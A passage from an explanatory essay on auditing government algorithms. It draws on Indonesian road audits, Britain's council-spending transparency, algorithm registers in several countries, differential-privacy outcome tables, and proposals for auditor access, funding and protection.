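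Even in audited villages, almost a fifth of the money was missing. Auditors found problems in 90% of villages, but most were paperwork problems, which rarely prove theft. Relatives of the project's head also became 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road, possibly because jobs for relatives replaced stolen cash. Still, an audit cost about $335 and reduced theft by about $468.

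The audits worked best where the village head faced re-election within two years. Olken estimates that only about 6% of spending went missing in those villages. This supports the responsive reading over the delegated one, because voters can punish a village head only if they hear what the auditors found. An office that reported in secret, as in the sealed city, would not have this effect.

### Britain's armchair auditors

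In August 2010 the British government said it would abolish the Audit Commission, the public body that oversaw and carried out much of the auditing of English councils. The announcement, *Eric Pickles to disband Audit Commission* (2010), promised savings of £50 million a year and "an army of armchair auditors", meaning residents who would check how councils spent their taxes. Private firms would take over the professional audits, and councils would choose their own auditors. Councils also began publishing monthly records of all their spending over £500.

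Worthy and Waugh (2024) report in *More open, more democratic or better at hiding* that people have made very little use of the spending data, and that businesses are the largest group of users. In an earlier study, *David Cameron's Transparency Revolution*, Worthy found that the data had led to some accountability, but mainly through people who were already monitoring government.

Some of those people achieved a lot. Local bloggers in Barnet, north London, discovered that the council had paid a private security firm more than £1 million without a tender or a contract, according to the government's *Armchair auditors are here to stay*. In *Open data at the local level*, written after five years of published spending data, Worthy (2015) still saw real potential in the data if the government reformed the scheme.

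Council data are hard to use. Research for Action's *Openness & Democracy in Local Government* (2025) draws on interviews with 26 people, including councillors, accountants and journalists. One knew an accounting professor who needed a week to understand a single council's budget. Councils use different formats and terms, and some publish scanned pages that a computer can't easily analyse. UKAuthority's *Councils still obscuring data from armchair auditors* reports an earlier complaint by a committee of MPs that councils did not present the information usefully and that councillors lacked the time and skills to scrutinise complex services.

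Apathy is only part of the explanation, because the British public makes many freedom of information requests. Worthy and Waugh cite an estimate that local government received 467,000 in 2017. Individuals often ask about parking, allotments or the condition of the roads. Like the Javanese workers who had lost wages, they make the effort when they have a question of their own.

Meanwhile, professional auditing deteriorated. Only 1% of local bodies published audited accounts for 2022/23 by the original deadline, according to *Addressing the local audit backlog in England* (2026). The government set new deadlines to clear the backlog, but many auditors could not meet them. For 2024/25 they issued 188 disclaimed opinions, which give no assurance that the accounts are right, according to ICAEW's *More local government bodies receive disclaimed audit opinions* (2026). There are close to 500 of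 these bodies, so nearly four in ten had no meaningful audit.

The government's guidance, *Local audit reform*, attributes this collapse to a shortage of capacity, complicated accounting rules and oversight split across several organisations. The Audit Commission's abolition contributed to that split, but nobody knows how well the Commission would have coped with the same pressures. Sixteen years after announcing the abolition, the government has launched a Local Audit Office, as Eichler (2026) reports in *New Local Audit Office launched to oversee council accounts*. The office will appoint councils' auditors and oversee the quality of their work.

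### What roads and council spending can't show about AI

Neither case involved an AI system. Olken could dig up a road to find out what was in it, but an auditor often has no equally good way to establish whether someone was a fraud risk. The experiment also let villagers attend a meeting and fill in a form without giving them the engineers' measurements, so it can't show what citizens would do with good evidence. It ran for only one round of projects, before villages and auditors had time to get to know each other.

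Britain's experience has no comparison group, and it concerns payments to suppliers rather than decisions about individuals. A claimant who has lost a benefit has a stronger motive to investigate than a taxpayer looking at a council's printing bill. The evidence in the studies of low use also mostly predates cheap language models. A resident can now ask a model to read hundreds of council documents, though the model can't supply records that the council never published.

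The free-riding problem probably carries over to government algorithms. Someone whose benefits are wrongly cut bears the whole loss and has a reason to fight it, like a worker with a missing wage. When a model selects one group slightly too often, each person bears only a small and uncertain part of the harm, as with thin gravel on a road. Professional auditors are likely to do better than volunteers in such cases, unless a newsroom or advocacy group has its own reason to pay for the work.

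### Delegating the work

Some checks, such as judging whether a police stop was constitutional, require professional skill. Delegating audits to a few reviewers bound by confidentiality rules also protects privacy, because they will see less of people's lives than thousands of volunteers would.

Delegation can also save a lot of work. If 50 neighbourhood groups each wanted to know a citywide failure rate to within 5 percentage points, they would have to review up to 385 recordings each, or 19,250 in total. A single office would need to review only 385 at most. But if every group wanted the rate for its own neighbourhood, the office would save on software and training but would have to review nearly as many recordings as the groups, because the required sample hardly depends on the size of the archive.

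One objection to delegating audits is capture, in which an auditor starts to serve the body it audits. Olken warns that villages might find it easier to bribe auditors they knew well, and suggests rotating them. When Britain abolished the Audit Commission, MPs urged the government to keep the people who commission auditors independent of the bodies under audit, according to BBC News' *Queen's Speech*. Citizen oversight is also vulnerable, as the comment forms showed. The risk of capture is therefore a good reason to let outsiders check professional audits, but not to abandon them.

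Governments can also cut an audit office's budget or abolish the office. Citizens who do the audits themselves face the same danger, because they rely on officials to answer their requests. Worthy and Waugh report that many council staff who handle freedom of information requests have poor or barely adequate resources. A legally protected budget would help an audit office more than volunteers could.

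A harder objection to answer is that an audit office may never examine what residents want to know. The Dutch office has closely examined only a handful of its government's hundreds of AI systems, so someone whose case depended on one of the others would have learned little about that system. Letting citizens trigger audits would help, but the office could not accept every request, and well-organised groups would probably submit the most. The office would need to keep some staff for random checks, which don't depend on anyone noticing a problem or knowing how to complain.

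### Whether audits help the wrong people

The AI Now Institute, an American research group that is critical of the technology industry, argues that audits put the main burden of accountability on "those with the fewest resources". It says audits can also strengthen large companies, which build their own audit tools and treat auditing as a cost of doing business. The institute is mainly concerned with companies, but its point about burdens applies to governments too, because an agency can release a dangerous system and leave the public to find the faults.

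A serious objection to the universal reading is that if accountability depends on citizens doing the auditing, a government can publish a mass of data and blame the public for not using it. The objection is weaker when the agency must pay for an independent audit or prove that a system is lawful before using it. The AI Now Institute acknowledges that audits by journalists and independent researchers have been pivotal in building campaigns against harmful systems.

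A weak audit can do harm by making a bad system look respectable. Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu call this "audit-washing" in the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*. They describe a privacy assessment that suggested Google had complied perfectly, although courts had ruled against the company in the same period. They also discuss a civil rights audit that Facebook commissioned. The auditors published severe criticisms in 2020, but Facebook would not commit to every change they recommended.

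Goodman and Tréhu want better audits, with clear rules about who conducts them, what they cover, why they take place and which standards apply. For example, in New York the court's monitor applied the same constitutional standard as police supervisors but judged far more stops unlawful. The monitor could do this only with access to the evidence.

Even a rigorous audit can distract from the question of whether a system should exist. The AI Now Institute cites Ben Gansky and Sean McDonald, who ask whether a system would be just if it worked perfectly. An audit can't settle that, because it measures a system against a standard someone has already chosen. But it can inform the decision by showing who is harmed, and campaigners have used audits to get facial recognition restricted.

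### Whether analysing surveillance data extends surveillance

People who want to end police surveillance, such as members of Los Angeles's Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, have reason to object even to an honest and careful audit. Each successful study of police footage gives the police another reason to keep recording and to store the footage for longer. A study can also produce tools for watching the public, as in Los Angeles, where annotators labelled drivers' behaviour as well as officers'. Favourable findings can protect a department, as when police in Pullman cited an unpublished study in their defence.

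The best reply is that the cameras are already running. If outsiders refuse to analyse the footage, only the police can, and New York's unreported stops stay hidden. An audit can also limit the intrusion by using a small random sample, removing names and reporting only totals. The police could delete most other footage after a short period, though this might destroy evidence that someone needs for a complaint.

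That reply is much weaker when a city is deciding whether to buy a new monitoring system, because being able to audit the system later does not justify installing it.

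## Measures that would let more people audit

A public list of government systems helps most if it includes planned ones, because the best time to object to a monitoring system is before an agency installs it. The US federal government's list of AI uses includes plans, and Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that nearly 60% of the uses with a known stage were still at the pilot stage or earlier.

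Someone who already knows about a system may still be unable to get its records or pay to analyse them. A list doesn't solve those problems, which need other measures, such as a legal right to data or a fund for auditors.

### Registers of government algorithms

Britain has a standard form, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, on which public bodies explain how and why they use an algorithmic tool. It became mandatory for central government in 2025. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website, counted 125 published records in spring 2026. Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus*, which is undated, counts 136 from 73 public bodies.

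According to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*, by December 2025 departments had published a record for every relevant tool they had identified by March 2025. This leaves out tools at the agencies attached to departments and tools that departments adopted later or overlooked. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* only encourages bodies outside central government to take part. It also allows exemptions, for instance where a record might harm law enforcement or help people cheat a system.

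The Dutch register is much larger. It held 1,450 descriptions on 5 June 2026, up from 1,034 the previous July, according to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026). Of the June total, 41 covered high-risk AI systems and 653 covered other algorithms that the government classes as "impactful". Amsterdam had published 69 descriptions. Maastricht had joined the register but published nothing, and Gouda had not joined. Only two of the 25 regional public health services had published anything. Some of these bodies may have no algorithms to report, but a resident can't tell them apart from bodies that have not yet published theirs.

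The Dutch tax authority's figures give a better idea of how much is missing, because the authority counted its algorithms first. By mid-2025 it had identified 84 impactful algorithms and published 35 descriptions, according to a ministry's letter in the government's official publications (Officiële Bekendmakingen). In September 2025 the responsible state secretary, E. van Marum, told parliament in a letter that it was too early for a legal duty to register algorithms (Tweede Kamer, 2025). Van Marum had instead asked the government's internal audit service to test whether the register was accurate and complete.

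The US federal list of AI uses had 3,611 entries in 2025. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the increase over 2024 at 105%, while Brookings puts it at 69%, because they start from different totals for 2024. Much of the growth came from better reporting. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425, but the agency told FedScoop that it had not greatly changed how it used AI (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). The list excludes the Defense Department and parts of the intelligence community, and because it is federal, it doesn't cover city police departments such as those in New York and Los Angeles.

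Federal agencies must publish more about "high-impact" uses, in which AI is a principal basis for a decision. They listed 445 of these, but Brookings found that over 85% of those in operation lacked some of the required information about risks. Agencies initially presumed that another 110 uses were high-impact, then decided that they were not. Valerie Wirtschafter, who worked on the Brookings analysis, told FedScoop that "principal basis" was an extremely narrow definition. If a model ranks welfare claimants for investigation and an employee makes the final decision, an agency might argue that the model is not a principal basis for that decision.

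A legal duty would probably bring in some of the missing entries, but it wouldn't be enough. Australian departments have had to publish statements about their use of AI since February 2025, and ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reports that many are hard to find or tell readers little. Someone independent also has to look for missing entries. An audit office could draw a random sample of departments, read their contracts and interview their staff, then check whether each system it found was in the register. The office could then estimate how complete the register was without inspecting the whole government.

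Registers take staff time to maintain, and agencies often worry that an entry will help fraudsters or hackers. An agency can usually publish an entry and leave out sensitive details, such as the exact score that triggers an investigation.

### Tables of outcomes

Claimants can learn from a register entry that a model helps choose whose benefits to review, but they need the model's results to check whether it selects disabled people too often. For each group, an agency could publish four totals, known as a confusion matrix: how many people the model flagged correctly, flagged wrongly, passed correctly and passed wrongly. Anybody with a calculator could then compare the groups, with no labelling and almost no computing.

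In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used only tables like these to examine the tax authority's model for detecting childcare benefit fraud. Its analysis became evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) cites this case and tests how well such tables work compared with other kinds of restricted data.

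The team used two public datasets, one covering 25,835 people released on parole in the state of Georgia and the other 221,702 people on low incomes in New York State. It trained a model on the first to predict who would reoffend, and a model on the second to predict who had public health insurance. It used 70% of each dataset for training and kept 30% for the audit, then repeated the process with 100 random splits. The team tested whether each model treated two racial groups differently, first with complete data and then with data it had reduced, damaged or replaced, and compared the results.

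For one test, the auditor received only the four totals for each group, with a small random number added to each total. This method, differential privacy, limits what anyone can learn about one person from a published table. A setting called epsilon (ε) controls the amount of noise, and the typical error in each total is

1/ε people.

With ε at 0.5, each total is typically off by about two people. If a model flagged 500 claimants out of 10,000, the published total might be 498 or 503, and the rate would still round to 5.0%. Zaccour and colleagues found that this setting was very unlikely to mislead an auditor, even with 1,000 people in the data. With more than 5,000 people, the audit still worked with ten times as much noise.

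Audits that used individual records were easier to spoil:

| What the auditor received | What happened to the audit |
|---|---|
| Totals for each group, with modest noise | Usually reached the right conclusion |
| Fewer than 1,000 individual records | Estimates varied widely, and some pointed to the wrong group |
| Records without an important input, so the model made different predictions | Could miss a large gap |
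| Records with some key values missing for the disadvantaged group only | Could exaggerate a small gap or understate a large one |
| Synthetic records | Understated every real gap |

Software can learn the patterns in real data and generate synthetic records of imaginary people, which an agency can share without handing over real people's details. In a test of four such programs, one made the models look fair however unfair they were, and the other three understated the unfairness. An agency could therefore appear cooperative by releasing a synthetic file that hides the discrimination an auditor is looking for.

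The results for small samples may be too pessimistic. When the true gap was 7 percentage points, more than 10% of the samples of 1,000 people pointed to the wrong group. By the usual formula, sampling error alone would cause this only about 1% of the time. The experiment also trained a new model for each split and resampled the data many times, which adds variation. Someone auditing a single, finished model would probably identify the wrong group less often.

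Missing inputs are a problem when an auditor has to run the model on incomplete records. The agency can avoid this by supplying the decisions the model actually made, so that the auditor can compare groups without knowing the inputs.

This was one of the simplest possible audits. Even accurate tables can reveal a gap but not its cause, and they rely on the agency's own record of actual outcomes. A welfare department usually learns whether a claim was wrong only if it investigates, so it can't fill in the totals for people the model didn't flag unless it also checks some of them at random. Zaccour and colleagues want agencies to publish noisy tables by default, as a supplement to auditors' access to individual records.

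The agency would pay for the tables, and the cost should be low if it already stores the results. Because the agency would be evaluating itself, an audit office with a right to the underlying records could recalculate a few tables each year to check them. Legislators can also require much more detailed figures, as New York's did with the How Many Stops Act.

### A legal right to data

The European Union already gives some outside researchers a right to data from large online platforms and search engines, but not from governments. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) explains the conditions in Article 40 of the Digital Services Act. A "vetted researcher" must belong to a research organisation and be independent of commercial interests. The project must help identify or understand risks that the platforms pose to society, and the researcher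 must show that the data are necessary and the request is proportionate. Approval covers only that project, and the researcher must publish the results free of charge.

Sources disagree about whether civil society groups qualify. Hartmann and colleagues warn that NGOs and investigative journalists may not, while Zaccour and colleagues list civil society organisations among those with access. Whether an organisation qualifies probably depends on its main purpose, since the definition includes any body whose primary goal is scientific research. A research charity might qualify, but a newsroom or a tenants' association almost certainly wouldn't.

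The EU's AI Act applies to public authorities as well as companies, but gives outsiders no similar right to the data they would need for an audit. For most high-risk systems that aren't part of another regulated product, the developer checks its own compliance. Before using most kinds of high-risk system, public bodies must assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights, but they do this themselves. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for stand-alone systems, such as those that assess benefit claims, and the later one is for AI built into regulated products.

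Hartmann and colleagues want the EU to amend the AI Act to give researchers and civil society access to data and models, at least for high-risk systems. They also want NGOs and journalists to have access under the Digital Services Act. They cite Wirecard, a German payments company whose accounts passed several professional audits before journalists exposed its fraud. The case is a good reason not to rely on a single profession, although it can't show that journalists are generally better auditors.

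Giving more people access to personal records increases the risk of a leak. Approving each project separately reduces it, as does making auditors work in a secure room, like the one at Los Angeles police headquarters. Outsiders could also send questions to a system that returns only totals with random noise added. Zaccour and colleagues report that researchers have already tried this on recommendation algorithms, with the operators' cooperation. A tenants' association could use such a system without seeing a neighbour's file, though it would need some help to ask the right questions.

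An agency could also let auditors run a test copy of its model on invented people, as reporters did with Rotterdam's fraud model. Such tests involve no personal data. Hartmann and colleagues list several audits that found serious problems by studying only a system's inputs and outputs. But these tests can't show how many real people a model has harmed, and a developer may object that auditors could steal a trade secret. The agency could meet that objection by keeping the model on its own computers and giving auditors only the scores.

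Even with a right of access, an auditor would need money for labelling and analysis. The agency would also have to prepare the data, and if it could charge fees as high as some American states allow for police video, many of the people with the right couldn't afford to use it.

### Choosing, paying and protecting auditors

Raji and colleagues review evidence from other industries on which ways of organising audits work. Some of the strongest evidence concerns who pays the auditors. In a two-year randomised trial of environmental audits, auditors reported more accurately when a common fund paid them than when the companies under audit did. Similarly, drivers who can choose who inspects their car tend to pick lenient testers, so strict testers lose business.

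The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to undergo an independent audit every year, but lets each platform choose its auditor and keep the same one for up to ten years in a row. In a study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, auditors were more lenient towards factories and other sites they had inspected before. The evidence for requiring organisations to change auditors regularly is mixed, however, because an auditor who knows an organisation well may also notice more.

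Raji and colleagues recommend that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditors, or that a central fund pay them. For government systems, the money could come from a levy that agencies pay on each new system. At 1% of the price, a €2.5 million system would raise €25,000, as much as Civio's grant for following up the BOSCO ruling. Taxpayers would ultimately pay the levy, but it would still help because the agency could no longer choose its auditor or withhold payment after a bad report. The benefit might be smaller than in the trial, which involved private companies, because government agencies don't lose customers or profits after a bad audit.

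Auditors also need skill and clear standards. In one study, food safety inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. In a randomised trial, training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent. Patients at 205 English hospitals reported cleaner wards during inspection periods, so unannounced checks may give a better picture of normal conditions. An agency that knew auditors were coming could temporarily change how staff use a model, though it couldn't easily change last year's decisions.

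Citizens could help decide what auditors examine by reporting problems with algorithms to a public complaints database. Complaints about American nursing homes predicted how well the homes did in later inspections, which suggests that such a database would be useful to auditors. Raji and colleagues note that people in low-income and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to report problems such as bad street conditions. Auditors who relied on the database would therefore need to seek out people who don't complain.

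Small groups also need legal protection. The advertising researchers whose accounts Facebook disabled received a cease-and-desist order, and a charity without lawyers might give up after receiving one. Raji and colleagues suggest that professional standards could limit accredited auditors' legal liability. Auditors who sold confidential information or misused the data could lose their accreditation.

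Accreditation could easily become another barrier. A neighbourhood group is unlikely to pay for a long course to do one audit. Raji and colleagues want public interest groups, law firms and journalists to be eligible as well as academics, and they prefer accreditation to government licensing, which tends to reduce how many people can offer a service. Governments could require accreditation only for access to sensitive records, since nobody should need it to analyse published data.

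Finally, auditors need a way to make their findings public. Raji and colleagues propose a register of audits, with at least a summary of every result, so that the audited body can't hide a bad one. As a compromise, American financial regulators keep certain defects they find at an audit firm private if the firm fixes them within 12 months. This may encourage quick repairs, but it would be a poor rule for a welfare model that had already cut people's benefits, because those people would need to know about the mistake to appeal.

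### Sharing computers and labels

Public computing programmes lend researchers time on powerful machines, and some are open to civil society. When the US government opened its pilot, the National AI Research Resource, in 2024, researchers at American non-profits and universities could apply. But such a programme would make little difference to an audit of ordinary size. Transcribing and labelling 700 hours of police footage now costs about $224 at commercial prices, and the staff time to write an application could easily cost more.

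Public computers would be more useful for analysing the images in 100,000 hours of video, a job that could cost $381,000. They could also help a group whose agreement with the police rules out commercial AI services but allows public machines. Taxpayers would pay for the computers, and programmes designed for scientists might give low priority to a charity that wanted to count police searches.

Groups can share labels too. Suppose ten neighbourhood associations in one city all want to know how often officers search the drivers they stop. Labelling 500 recordings would take about 190 hours, or 19 hours for each association if they divided the work. They could also reuse the software and instructions from the Los Angeles project.

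Sharing labels between cities saves less work. An association in Chicago could use labels from Los Angeles to develop its instructions for a model, but it would still need people to label a random sample of Chicago recordings, because the model might make different mistakes there. Labels are useful only to people who agree with the definitions behind them, so labels for searches would be easier to share than ratings of respect. Research funders could pay for a shared collection of factual labels and require the teams they support to contribute to it, after removing names and other identifying details.

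Outcome tables would remove the most barriers for a small group, but they work only where an agency already records the results. An outsider who wants to audit police footage would need a right of access and money for labelling.

| Measure | Knowing the system exists | Getting records | Labelling | Computing | Money | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register of algorithms | Yes | No | No | No | Saves some searching | The agency |
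| Outcome tables with noise | Partly | Totals only | None needed | Very little needed | Yes | The agency |
| Test copy of a model | No | No real cases | None needed | Little needed | Partly | The agency |
| Right of access | No | Yes, for those who qualify | No | No | No | The agency prepares the data, and the auditor pays for the rest |
| Central fund for auditors | No | Only with a right of access | Yes | Yes | Yes | Agencies through a levy, or taxpayers directly |
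| Legal protection for auditors | No | Partly | No | No | Lower legal costs | Little direct cost |
| Shared labels and open tools | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | Research funders and volunteers |
| Public computing | No | No | No | Yes | Partly | Taxpayers |
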